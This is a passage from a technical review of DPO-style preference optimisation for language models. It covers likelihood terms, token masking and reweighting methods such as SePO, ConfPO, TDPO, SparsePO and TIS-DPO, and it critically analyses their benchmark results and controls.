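DPO with the likelihood term beat DPO without it by 11 points on the same pairs. The preferred solutions became less probable under DPO alone and more probable with the added term. SFT alone raised the probability of the rejected solutions almost as much as that of the preferred ones, as entanglement predicts when similar solutions have similar gradients. Here DPO separates the solutions, and the likelihood term keeps the correct ones probable.

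### Results on chat and summaries

The same term did poorly in a test by Im and colleagues, who trained three models on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the average change on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks:

| Training | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | OLMo 7B SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
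| DPO | 23.7% / −2.8 | 21.7% / −3.2 | 9.0% / −1.6 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 20.1% / +3.9 | 4.1% / +0.5 | 2.7% / −4.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2% / +0.8 | 15.9% / +1.4 | 4.4% / +1.3 |
| N-DPO | 25.5% / −1.0 | 25.0% / +3.0 | 9.9% / +0.7 |

DPO-Positive preserved general ability on all three models but left chat quality at or below its starting level. Adding the likelihood term improved chat quality less than DPO did on Mistral and did serious harm on the other two models. The Llama model trained with this term ranked only 37.7% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly, worse than guessing, so the term probably overwhelmed the preference loss. This result shows that a badly balanced likelihood term can harm chat quality, but not that every likelihood term does.

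N-DPO beat DPO on both measures for all three models, and on Llama the preferred responses kept roughly their original probability. An ablation without the penalty did worse, so averaging the log-ratios doesn't explain the whole gain. But the evidence comes from N-DPO's developers. The penalty was also less reliable when they added it to SimPO, where length-controlled win rates rose for OLMo but fell slightly for Mistral and Llama.

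Im and colleagues also found that, in the Llama model trained with DPO, most token log-ratios lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each response was typically around −10. One such token lowers a response's log probability as much as 100 tokens with a log-ratio of −0.1. N-DPO made these extreme values less extreme but barely changed the overall distribution. Much of the fall in a response's probability can therefore come from a few tokens, which may explain why the responses a DPO model generates improve even as the preferred responses become less probable.

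The evidence on whether DPO-Shift improves quality is mixed. On MT-Bench, a chat benchmark with 80 questions, Llama 3 8B scored 6.51 out of 10 with DPO, 6.74 with DPO-Shift at $f$ = 0.9, and 6.44 at $f$ = 0.95. Yang and colleagues tried 16 schedules for $f$ on both Llama and Qwen 2 7B. Seven beat DPO on Llama, but only three did on Qwen. With so many attempts, the best score is probably partly luck.

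The effect on likelihood was much clearer. Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, was 19.0 on held-out preferred responses after DPO and 4.5 with $f$ = 0.95. Yang and colleagues present the lower perplexity as a further advantage, but perplexity measures only likelihood. They also report higher win rates against DPO, from a judge that was given the dataset's reference answer and considered how close each response was to it. That test favours a method that keeps the preferred responses probable.

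SquaredPO's developers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the Reddit summaries and compared it with the untrained model. These are the win rates:

| Passes over the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the decline but barely improved on the starting model. Under DPO, 99.6% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. After one pass, when over-optimisation had not yet hurt DPO, the two methods scored almost the same on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. The experiments used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, which may have limited its performance.

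DPO-Positive in Im and colleagues' tests and SquaredPO on summaries are therefore the clearest cases of a loss protecting the preferred response's probability without producing better responses. By contrast, *AIPO* (2024), which trains over several rounds of new pairs, improved performance even though both responses became less probable. *AIPO* still added a likelihood term because rapid changes in the policy's outputs might be unstable.

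The case for the likelihood term is strongest when the preferred responses are verified solutions, because making a correct solution more probable is then a goal in itself. For chat, N-DPO has the most promising results so far. A developer who tries any of these losses should also compare it with an earlier checkpoint of ordinary DPO, since a loss that only moves the policy less will also keep the likelihood of preferred responses from falling as far.

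## Masking or reweighting tokens

The losses in the last section change how strongly DPO pushes on each response as a whole. Other methods change how strongly it pushes on each token, so that a wrong date can count for more than a comma. They all need a rule for choosing the weights, because the preference label doesn't show which tokens made one response preferable to the other.

### The weighted margin

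Let $\omega_t$ be the weight of token $t$. The margin becomes

$$\tilde m = \beta\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w} \omega_t^w a_t^w - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l} \omega_t^l a_t^l\right]$$

and the loss is $-\log \sigma(\tilde m)$. If every weight is 1, this is the DPO loss. Weights of $1/T$ for a response of $T$ tokens give length-normalised DPO, and SamPO uses weights of 0 and 1 that it draws at random.

The derivative of the loss with respect to one token's log-ratio is $-\beta\,\omega_t\,\sigma(-\tilde m)$ for a preferred token, with the opposite sign for a rejected token. A token's weight $\omega_t$ therefore scales its own derivative directly, and it slightly affects all the other tokens of the pair through the gradient weight $\sigma(-\tilde m)$.

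Masking the second and third tokens of both responses in the worked pair, with β = 0.1, gives these values:

| | Preferred sum | Rejected sum | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | +0.6 | −1.4 | 0.20 | 0.598 | 0.450 |
| Tokens 1 and 4 only | +0.7 | −1.5 | 0.22 | 0.589 | 0.445 |

The policy is the same in both rows. The loss is lower in the second only because the mask leaves out two tokens that had moved in the wrong direction. Losses from runs with different masks are therefore not comparable, so a developer who trains with a mask should also log the ordinary margin.

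Multiplying every token's weight by a constant has the same effect as multiplying β by that constant. If a method's weights average 0.5, its effective β is half the nominal one, so a fair comparison with DPO requires tuning β separately for each method.

When both responses open with the same tokens, weighting can also keep those tokens' terms from cancelling. The net coefficient of each shared token is $\beta(\omega_t^w - \omega_t^l)$, which is zero only if the rule gives the token the same weight in both responses.

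### A masked token stays in the context

Masking a token removes its log-ratio from the score but leaves the token in the text, so the policy still conditions on it when predicting later tokens. In "The war ended in 1945, when Germany surrendered", masking the year doesn't change the log-ratio of "Germany", because the policy still computes that word's probability given "1945". Deleting the year would change the probability of every later word.

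Masking a token removes its own term from the loss, but its probability can still change through updates for other tokens, as with a shared opening. Gradients from later tokens even pass through the network's internal representation of the masked token. Keeping its probability from changing would need a separate penalty.

### What happens to the derivation

RLHF applies the same penalty strength β at every position. Suppose instead that the strength is $\beta\,\omega(s_t)$, where the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far. The earlier calculation for single tokens then gives

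$$\beta\,\omega(s_t) \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The intermediate values $V^*$ still cancel in the sum over a response's tokens, and $V^*(s_0)$ still cancels between the two responses, leaving only the weighted margin. So a weighted DPO loss follows from an RLHF objective, though a different one, if the weights are positive, stay fixed during training and depend only on the text before each token.

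Most of the rules below break at least one of these conditions because they set the weight using the token itself, later tokens or the preference label. The extra terms then generally don't cancel. Such a loss may still work well, but showing which policy it leads to would require a new derivation.

The formula also shows that a high weight, like a high β, makes the policy learn a token faster at first but keeps it closer to the reference model at the optimum. In the earlier example with three responses, the best policy with β = 1 gives token d a probability of 0.90 after A. A weight of 2 at that position lowers this probability to 0.75, and a weight of 0.5 raises it to 0.99. The faster learning probably matters more in practice, because most runs stop well before the optimum. With a weight of 0, the log-ratio drops out and the loss doesn't determine the policy at that position.

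### Fixed rules

The simplest rule masks a fixed list of tokens. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes DPO training that masks special formatting tokens in both the chosen and rejected responses. These are the header tokens, which show whose turn it is, and the termination tokens, which end a turn. The developers had observed that including these tokens in the loss could make the model repeat itself at the end of a response or stop abruptly. They suspected this happened because the same tokens appear in both responses, so the loss raises and lowers their probability at once.

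A header at the start of both responses causes no conflict because its two terms cancel exactly. The termination token follows different text in each response, so the upward push in the preferred response and the downward push in the rejected one both remain. The contexts are still similar, so the token's logit moves in the same direction in both, as with the shared word "Germany" in the last section. The movement is proportional to the token's probability after the rejected response minus its probability after the preferred one.

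Suppose the policy ends its turn with probability 0.95 after the preferred response and 0.60 after the rejected one. Subtracting the first from the second gives −0.35, so stopping becomes less likely in both contexts, which could cause repetition. If the probabilities are swapped, stopping becomes more likely in both, which could cause abrupt endings. The developers' explanation therefore fits both symptoms. But the report gives no figures for runs with and without the mask, and the recipe also included a likelihood term on the preferred response, which could also have stabilised training.

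The mask also prevents the loss from directly lowering the probability of an early ending, even when people rejected the response because it stopped too early. It doesn't remove the loss's incentive for longer responses, which comes from the other tokens.

Saini and colleagues use another fixed rule, which masks frequent tokens.

### Selection by a scoring model

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, use DPO itself to find the important tokens. Their method, SePO, first trains a small model with SFT and then with DPO. Each token's score is the log-ratio of its probabilities under these two versions. SePO keeps the 30% of tokens with the highest scores in the preferred response and the 30% with the lowest scores in the rejected one. It then trains the larger policy on these tokens alone. Like SimPO, it uses average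 log probability and no reference model.

The scoring models had about 1 billion parameters and learned from the UltraFeedback pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Policy | Before training | DPO | SimPO | SePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B Chat | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 3.8% | 5.7% | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.0% | 12.8% | 11.8% | 14.3% |
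| Llama 2 7B Chat | 5.4% | 7.8% | 13.6% | 14.4% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 8.4% | 13.7% | 16.4% | 17.5% |

SimPO is the fairer baseline, because its loss is the closest to SePO's. SePO leads SimPO by about one point for the two larger Llama models. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a single win rate near 15% is 1.3 points, so the consistent result across all five models is stronger evidence than the result for any one of them.

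A second experiment casts doubt on whether the lead comes from leaving tokens out. When Yang and colleagues kept 50% of the tokens in both responses instead of 10%, the win rate of Llama 2 7B rose from 8.4% to 14.8%, and it stayed at about 14.7% when they kept more. If the discarded tokens were mostly noise, adding them back should have lowered the win rate. For TinyLlama, keeping more of the rejected response did lower it in four of five comparisons, so lowering the probability of fewer rejected tokens may help small models.

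Training on poorly chosen tokens harms the model. Llama 2 7B ended up worse than before training when the scoring model had learned from less than half of the pairs, and for the 13B model the threshold was 70%. This is a risk because DPO's token scores are often unreliable, as the tests on marked errors in maths solutions showed. SePO was less successful on maths and coding questions than on writing. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on scattered tokens interrupts the logic of a solution.

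The researchers also claim that SePO reduces over-optimisation. They trained Llama 2 13B on Anthropic's dialogue data, whose responses are weaker than the model's own. The length-controlled win rate fell from 8.4% to 7.4% with DPO but rose to 8.8% with SePO. These are final scores from single settings, so they don't show a win rate that rises and then falls, and the researchers didn't plot it against KL divergence. SePO may have scored higher because it learned less from poor data.

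### Selection by the policy's own confidence

SePO needs a second model to score the tokens, but *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses only the probabilities that the policy already computes. It keeps a token if the policy gives it a probability no higher than the average for that response. In the worked pair, the average is 0.55 for both responses, so ConfPO keeps tokens 1 and 4 and masks tokens 2 and 3, as in the table above.

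This mask removes half of the tokens, but in the earlier table for the worked pair, those four tokens account for only 17% of the total push on the tokens' own logits. Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in real runs, where the size of a token's gradient correlated strongly with its improbability. This is almost inevitable because, under the softmax gradient, a token's rate is $1 - p$. A token with a large gradient has much influence on training, but people didn't necessarily care about it.

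Training runs are better evidence of that. Yoon and colleagues compared training on only the confident tokens, only the unconfident tokens, and all tokens. Training on the unconfident tokens gave the highest win rate, while training on the confident ones brought no improvement or made the model worse. All three runs reached high reward accuracy on the tokens used for training.

Most of the experiments apply the rule to SimPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, followed by raw win rates. Neither is comparable with the earlier SimPO results, which used a different version of the GPT-4 judge.

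| Starting model | SimPO | ConfPO | Change in response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, own SFT | 27.1 / 23.4 | 28.9 / 26.7 | +1% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 37.0 / 37.3 | 39.1 / 38.4 | −2% |
| Llama 3 8B, own SFT | 27.0 / 25.7 | 28.3 / 32.7 | +52% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 48.8 / 44.4 | 49.1 / 45.0 | +1% |

The largest gain, 7 points in the raw win rate for Llama 3 8B, came with responses that were 50% longer. After correction for length, the gains range from 0.3 to 2.1 points, and each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. ConfPO also scored higher on Arena-Hard for all four models, but the paper reports the same confidence interval for ConfPO for all four. Three of the four scores lie outside it, so those intervals must be wrong.

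With DPO in place of SimPO, the same mask raised the length-controlled win rate from 18.1% to 23.3% for Mistral and from 25.4% to 29.4% for Llama 3. These gains are larger, but Yoon and colleagues trained only the masked versions and used Meng and colleagues' public checkpoints as the DPO baselines. Differences in the setup may therefore account for part of the gains.

A control experiment supports the choice of which tokens to mask. When the researchers masked the same share of tokens at random, the length-controlled win rates fell to 23.3% and 24.0%, below those of SimPO without a mask. Random sampling helped in Lu and colleagues' experiments with SamPO because it corrected for unequal response lengths. SimPO already corrects for length by averaging, so a random mask only adds noise.

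ConfPO has the most direct test of the failure it is meant to reduce, over-optimisation. Yoon and colleagues ran training many times with different settings and plotted alignment scores against KL divergence from the reference model. For both models they tested, ConfPO scored higher than SimPO at the same divergence. The result doesn't show that ConfPO avoids a decline if training goes on too long, because each point is a separately trained model, not a checkpoint from one run.

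The threshold depends on the whole response, so in DPO the mask can keep a token from a shared opening in one response and drop it in the other. Suppose the token has a probability of 0.55, and the averages are 0.6 for the preferred response and 0.5 for the rejected one. The mask keeps the token only in the preferred response, so the loss pushes its probability up although both responses contain it. The share of tokens the mask keeps also grew during training, from about 40% to 45% for Mistral and 49% for Llama 3.

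### Adding a KL term at each token

*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) leaves all weights at 1 and changes the score itself. The method, TDPO, aims to stop the KL divergence from growing much faster on one response than on the other. Let

$$F_t = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

be the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token, with the reference model first. The first version of TDPO replaces each log-ratio $a_t$ in the margin with $a_t + F_t$.

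Since $-F_t$ is the average log-ratio over tokens sampled from the reference model, the new score is a token's log-ratio minus that average. In the earlier two-response example, the log-ratios are 0.59 and −1.61 and their average is −0.51, so the new scores are +1.10 and −1.10.

The added term changes the gradient in a simple way. For the logit $z_v$ of any token $v$ in the vocabulary,

$$\frac{\partial (a_t + F_t)}{\partial z_v} = \mathbf{1}[v = y_t] - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

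which is DPO's gradient with the reference model's probability in place of the policy's. The two methods therefore start with the same update and diverge later. Suppose the reference model gives a rejected token a probability of 0.9 and training has lowered it to 0.01. DPO still pushes the token's logit down at a rate of 0.99, while TDPO does so at 0.1. The other tokens' logits rise in proportion to their reference probabilities, which should weaken the squeezing effect, since the currently most probable token gets no extra boost.

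For a preferred token, the change works against the goal. If training has raised the token's probability from 0.1 to 0.99, DPO's rate has dropped to 0.01, but TDPO's is still 0.9, so the term increases the KL divergence on preferred responses. TDPO's second version blocks the gradient of the preferred-response part of the term and multiplies the whole correction by a constant α.

Other groups' comparisons suggest that TDPO makes little difference to quality. *TGDPO* (2025), which proposes using an existing token-level reward, found that TDPO's scores on three chat benchmarks were very close to DPO's. In *SparsePO*, Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 1.4B on Anthropic's dialogue data. On a set of reasoning and instruction tests, DPO and the first version of TDPO both averaged 5.7, while the second version averaged 5.3. In their experiment with film reviews, the policy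 moved slightly further from the reference model with the second version than with the first, but its reward was no higher.

### Learned masks

TDPO measures the KL divergence at every token. Christopoulou and colleagues argue this is too strict, because only a few tokens need to stay close to the reference model. Their method, SparsePO, multiplies each token's log-ratio and KL term by learned weights between 0 and 1. The two weights can be the same or different.

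A small network, trained together with the policy, computes the weights from the reference model's hidden states in all its layers. Its last step sets negative values to zero, so many weights are exactly 0. Yuan and colleagues' untested mask needs an explicit penalty to produce zeros. A second version of SparsePO, MaPO, computes the weights from the reference model's average activations instead of learning them.

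Christopoulou and colleagues supply a new derivation for their loss. Like the one above, it multiplies the penalty strength at each position by the weight, and it requires weights that are above zero and depend on the reference model and earlier tokens only. The method departs from it in several places:

- The learned weights reach zero, where the formula for the optimal policy would divide by zero.
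- The derivation gives the log-ratio and the KL term the same weight, so it doesn't cover the version with two different masks.
- MaPO standardises its activations over the whole response, so a token's weight depends on later tokens.
- The final KL term measures the divergence with the policy first, and its sign is opposite to TDPO's. The derivation averages over the reference model, which would lead to TDPO's term instead.

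Because of the last point, the printed loss doesn't reduce to TDPO when all the weights are 1, although the paper states that it does. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (2025) presents TDPO, SparsePO and the importance-weighted TIS-DPO as cases of one general loss. This shared formula makes the methods easier to compare but doesn't justify a particular set of weights.

In the film-review experiment, the mask on the log-ratios behaved as intended. It started with about 80% of the weights at zero, and in an example review it kept phrases such as "watch it again". By the end of training, that share had fallen to as little as 20% in some runs. SparsePO allowed much larger KL divergences than the other methods with little or no loss of reward. This may give more varied text, but it lets the policy move further from the reference model, so SparsePO does not remedy over-optimisation.

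The results on other tasks were mixed:

| Model and task | DPO | SparsePO, one mask | SparsePO, two masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, reasoning and instruction tests | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| StarCoder 1B, HumanEval, first attempt correct | 14.6% | 14.2% | 14.4% |
| StarCoder 1B, MBPP, first attempt correct | 21.4% | 20.9% | 19.8% |
| StarCoder 1B, MBPP, one of 100 attempts correct | 62.4% | 64.8% | 62.0% |

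On HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of programming problems, the only clear gain was 2.4 points on MBPP with 100 attempts, or 12 of 500 problems. In the first row, the SFT model that all the methods started from scored 7.2, better than any of them. On Reddit summaries, SparsePO improved the balance between relevance and variety but lowered a combined measure of faithfulness and variety.

In the most informative comparison, which used Pythia 410M, the learned mask averaged 8.1 on the reasoning and instruction tests, random weights between 0 and 1 averaged 7.5, and a learned mask limited to 0 and 1 averaged 7.0. But changing the weight decay of the learned mask, a minor training setting, moved its score between 7.5 and 8.1, so its advantage over random weights is no larger than the effect of that setting.

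### Importance weights

*TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that DPO would work best on data in which every token has the same expected reward. Real data isn't like this, since a good response can contain bad tokens. The method corrects for the difference with importance sampling, which reweights samples from one distribution to stand in for samples from another.

The weights come from two contrasting models, $\pi^+$, which favours good tokens, and $\pi^-$, which favours bad ones. A token's weight is $e^{c_t}$ in the preferred response and $e^{-c_t}$ in the rejected one, where $c_t = \log(\pi^+/\pi^-)$, clipped to between −0.5 and 1.5. The loss also contains a weighted KL term like SparsePO's, but this term made little difference in an ablation.

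Liu and colleagues built the two models in three ways. They gave the same model opposite instructions (to be harmless or harmful), fine-tuned one copy on the preferred responses and another on the rejected ones, or ran DPO once with the normal labels and once with the labels swapped. They then trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. In the table, a safety classifier judges responses to harmful prompts, and GPT-4 compares each method's responses with DPO's.

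| Source of the weights | Llama 2 7B, safe | Llama 2 7B, win rate | Mistral 7B, safe | Mistral 7B, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 74.4% | – | 81.2% | – |
| Opposite instructions | 75.9% | 49.4% | 80.1% | 48.9% |
| Two SFT models | 89.6% | 66.7% | 93.6% | 66.7% |
| Two DPO models | 96.7% | 79.3% | 98.7% | 80.5% |

These are by far the largest gains of any weighting method here, and helpfulness scores barely changed. However, the results were reported by the method's own developers, and the table appears to have at least one copying error, since TDPO and the version with opposite instructions have identical values for Llama 2 on all eight scores other than win rates.

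The controls also do not establish the cause. Safety was 74.9% with all weights equal to 1, and 21% with random weights between −0.5 and 1.5, the limits for $c_t$. If Liu and colleagues used these random numbers directly as weights, about a quarter of the tokens had negative weights and were pushed in the wrong direction, which would explain the poor result regardless of which tokens matter.

The equal-weight control doesn't match the real weights either. Those range from 0.61 to 4.48 in preferred responses and from 0.22 to 1.65 in rejected ones, so the method probably gives more weight to the preferred response overall, as DPO-Shift does. A control that gave every token the method's average weight for its response, preferred or rejected, would separate the effect of this imbalance from the effect of which tokens get more weight.

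The rule also trains directly on openings that both responses share, which DPO does not. If $c_t$ = 0.5, a shared token has a weight of 1.65 in the preferred response and 0.61 in the rejected one, which leaves a net upward weight of 1.04. When both responses begin with the same refusal and $\pi^+$ favours it, training makes that refusal more probable. This could partly explain the gain in safety, but nobody has tested it.

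Liu and colleagues also argue that TIS-DPO avoids likelihood displacement, because on the Reddit summaries the reward of the preferred responses fell under DPO and rose under TIS-DPO. But they plotted the weighted reward, which can rise even when a response loses probability, so the result doesn't show whether TIS-DPO prevented displacement. For example, suppose two tokens have log-ratios of +0.3 and −0.6, with weights of 4.48 and 0.61. The weighted sum is +0.98, but the ordinary sum is −0.3, which means the response has become less likely.

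In *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) estimate each token's importance from gradients. Their method, TI-DPO, takes the highest logit for the token that would follow the response and computes how strongly that logit depends on each earlier token. It normalises these values and mixes them with a bell curve over the positions. The curve gives more weight to tokens in the middle, which is meant to offset language models' tendency to neglect the middle of a text.

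These weights are only weakly linked to people's preferences. A token can strongly influence what comes after the response without being a reason anyone preferred that response. The bell curve alone gives the middle token 7.4 times the weight of the first or last one, so in a maths solution that ends with a wrong answer, it would give the decisive token one of the lowest weights.

TI-DPO also adds a loss that pulls a newly generated response towards the preferred one and away from the rejected one. Yang and colleagues report an average benchmark score of 62.3, including 67.0 on HumanEval and 75.7 on the instruction-following test IFEval, and more varied output than DPO's. These scores are for the whole method, and they don't measure whether it is less sensitive to noisy data, which was its main aim. Yang and colleagues also prove that TI-DPO's loss has a tighter bound than DPO's, but a different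 set of weights can lower the loss without changing the policy, as the worked pair shows.

### What the methods cost to run

A mask doesn't make training cheaper, because the policy still has to process every token as context. The extra work differs a lot between methods:

| Method | Before training | At each training step | Main new settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of tokens | – | – | the list |
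| SePO | SFT and DPO of a small model, scoring of all tokens | – | share of tokens to keep |
| ConfPO | – | – | threshold |
| TDPO | – | KL divergence at every position | α, in the second version |
| SparsePO | – | the same, plus the mask network | regularisation of the mask |
| TIS-DPO | two further training runs (none with instructions), scoring of all tokens | KL divergence at every position | cut-offs for the scores |
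| TI-DPO | – | a backward pass per response for the weights, one generated response | balance of the two weights, added loss |

SePO saves memory because its final stage has no reference model, but the small model must use the same tokenizer as the policy. The KL terms in TDPO, SparsePO and TIS-DPO make it hard to compute the reference probabilities once and store them. Ordinary DPO needs only one reference probability per response token, while a KL divergence needs the probability of every vocabulary token at each position. For a 200-token response and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 10 million numbers, so in practice the reference model has to stay in memory throughout training.

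## Testing whether a token mask helps

Masking frequent tokens is a convenient test case because the rule is simple. Saini and colleagues count how often each token type (an entry in the vocabulary, such as "the") occurs in the training responses and leave the most common types out of the DPO score. The method needs no second model or learned weights. Their September 2026 preprint reports higher scores than DPO's on two models, but a mask changes several things at once, so the choice of tokens may not have caused the gain.

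### The case against frequent tokens

Saini and colleagues first audited Anthropic's dialogue data with the Qwen tokenizer. They found that 69 token types made up 55.1% of all response tokens and 85.9% of the overlap between the two responses in a pair. The overlap count ignores position, so if "the" occurs 12 times in one response and 9 times in the other, it adds 9.

The second figure is partly automatic, since common words appear in nearly every response and rare ones seldom appear in both. Overlapping tokens also don't necessarily cancel in the loss, because their contexts differ once the responses diverge. The concentration was weaker in newer data, where Llama 3 wrote the responses to UltraFeedback prompts. Depending on the tokenizer, 50 to 53 types covered 36–41% of the tokens and 47–52% of the overlap.

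A better test is whether a token type that leans towards preferred responses in one set of pairs does so again in another. The researchers estimated each type's lean on 4,000 pairs of the newer data and checked it on 1,961 others. With the Llama 3 tokenizer, the repeatable lean was about five times as strong for the rarer types as for the frequent ones. It was also stronger for the rarer types with the other two tokenizers. The lean was tiny for both groups, so the presence of a particular word is weak evidence of which response won.

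They then edited dialogue responses and had PairRM, a published model that compares two responses, choose the better one:

| Text that PairRM compared | Agreement with human labels | Average score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Full responses | 67.8% | 1.90 |
| Frequent tokens only | 51.7% | 0.09 |
| Everything except the frequent tokens | 61.4% | 0.97 |
| Full responses minus a similar number of random tokens | 56.7% | 0.60 |

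Guessing would give 50%. The second row is weak evidence because a string of commas and articles is unlike PairRM's training text. The last two rows are more useful. Deleting frequent tokens did less damage than deleting random ones, so frequent tokens probably carry less information about the preference. But deletion is a harsher change than a mask, which leaves every token in the context.

The researchers also measured the cosine between the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses at several checkpoints of a DPO run. Leaving out the frequent tokens lowered it each time, which they read as a sign of less gradient entanglement. But this doesn't establish that the preferred response keeps its probability. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the full preferred response, and $\tilde g_w$ and $\tilde g_l$ the gradients of the two masked scores. A masked step changes the preferred response's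 log probability by

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\big(\langle g_w, \tilde g_w\rangle - \langle g_w, \tilde g_l\rangle\big)$$

The cosine between $\tilde g_w$ and $\tilde g_l$ doesn't determine either term. The paper doesn't report the preferred response's probability during training, which would have answered the question directly.

### The rule and its results

The mask gives a token the weight 0 if its type makes up more than 0.2% of the response tokens in the first 4,000 training pairs, and 1 otherwise. The weight depends only on the type, so a token has the same weight in both responses and shared openings still cancel. The mask covers about 50 types, mostly function words, punctuation, formatting symbols and line breaks.

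The threshold is one occurrence per 500 tokens, so a token that ends every response exceeds it if responses average fewer than 500 tokens. The full list Saini and colleagues published for their audit with the Llama 3 tokenizer contains the end-of-response token and the digits 1 to 4. The list the rule produces is worth checking before reusing the rule, because masking digits in maths solutions removes tokens that can decide whether an answer is correct, and masking the end token removes the loss's direct influence on when the policy stops.

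For the main experiment, each model wrote five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became the pair. Training took one pass over the pairs, in batches of 128. DPO and the mask both used β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

| Measure | Qwen2.5 7B, DPO | Qwen2.5 7B, mask | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 49.72% | 52.78% | 50.43% | 53.06% |
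| Arena-Hard win rate | 52.1% | 53.4% | 34.9% | 36.5% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 8.43 | 8.53 | 7.66 | 7.89 |
| Average score from a reward model | 1.23 | 1.31 | 2.15 | 2.20 |

The mask beat DPO on all four measures for both models. It also beat five other methods, including SePO and SparsePO, but its AlpacaEval lead over the best of them was only 1.4 points for one model and 1.1 for the other, with stated uncertainties of 0.5 to 0.7 points. The paper doesn't report how many training seeds were used, so these uncertainties may leave out variation between training runs. It also doesn't report response lengths.

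### What the controls rule out

Saini and colleagues varied the threshold on Llama 3:

| Types masked | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 50.43% | 2.15 |
| About 25 | 48.15% | 1.65 |
| About 50 | 53.06% | 2.20 |
| About 100 | 42.70% | 1.44 |

Masking the 25 most frequent token types lowered the win rate by 2.3 points, though it should have brought part of the gain if those tokens only added noise. The thresholds also show that the runs differ in a small share of tokens. The types ranked about 26th to 50th each make up 0.2% to 0.41% of the tokens, or 5–10% together, and adding them to the mask raised the win rate by 4.9 points. Adding the next 50 types, which account for another 4–10%, lowered it by 10.4 points.

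The argument about shared, uninformative words gives no reason to expect such a narrow peak. If the researchers chose the threshold from these runs, the Llama 3 gain also partly reflects picking the best of three attempts. In that case, the Qwen result, which uses the same threshold, is more reliable evidence.

A second set of runs kept the number of masked types at 50 but changed which ones. Masking random types gave 50.18%, and masking rare types gave 49.55%. The random mask removed almost no tokens, so the comparison doesn't prove that frequency matters. In the paper's appendix, 52 frequent types covered 37.6% of the tokens in a set of training pairs, while random selections needed about 20,900 types on average to cover the same share. At that rate, 50 random types would cover roughly 0.09% of tokens, or one in 1,100, so most responses in the random-mask run probably lost none.

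So these two runs are close to repetitions of ordinary DPO, and the three results (50.43%, 50.18% and 49.55%) give a rough idea of the noise. The mask's gain of 2.6 points is clearly larger than that spread, so it is unlikely to be pure luck. But the comparison can't show whether the gain comes from masking *frequent* tokens or from masking *many* tokens.

The 20,900-type selections would have been the right control, but Saini and colleagues used them only to count tokens, not to train a model with such a mask. At equal coverage, the frequent types held 49.0% of the overlap and the random ones 37.5%. Saini and colleagues also trained a model with soft weights that favour rare types, and it scored 50.62%, barely above DPO.

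### A mask also changes the gradient weight

Let $k$ be the part of the margin that comes from the retained tokens and $h$ the part from the masked ones, both including β. The descent directions are

$$\text{DPO: } \sigma(-k-h)\,\nabla(k+h) \qquad\qquad \text{mask: } \sigma(-k)\,\nabla k$$

The mask removes $\nabla h$, as intended, but it also changes the factor in front of $\nabla k$. Saini and colleagues acknowledge that their method combines the two effects.

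| Retained margin $k$ | Masked margin $h$ | Weight under DPO | Weight under the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.047 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

In the second row, the gradient on the retained tokens is almost six times what it would be under DPO, and the pair keeps affecting the policy long after its effect under DPO would have nearly vanished. Dividing β by 3 would produce the same gradient weight for this pair without masking anything. An improvement seen with the mask may therefore come from a lower effective β.

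How much this matters depends on the margins, which the paper doesn't report. In the third row, where β = 0.01 and the log-ratio difference is 50, the gradient weight rises by only 13%. At such a low β, the difference would have to reach the hundreds for the weight to change as much as in the second row.

Saini and colleagues tried β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. DPO and the mask both did best at 0.01, the lowest, so the search doesn't establish DPO's best score on this data. If the mask removed 40% of the margin from every pair, it would resemble DPO with β = 0.006, which they didn't try. A lower β might not have helped, since Mistral's win rate was lower at 0.005 than at 0.01 in experiments by Liu, Liu and Cohan.

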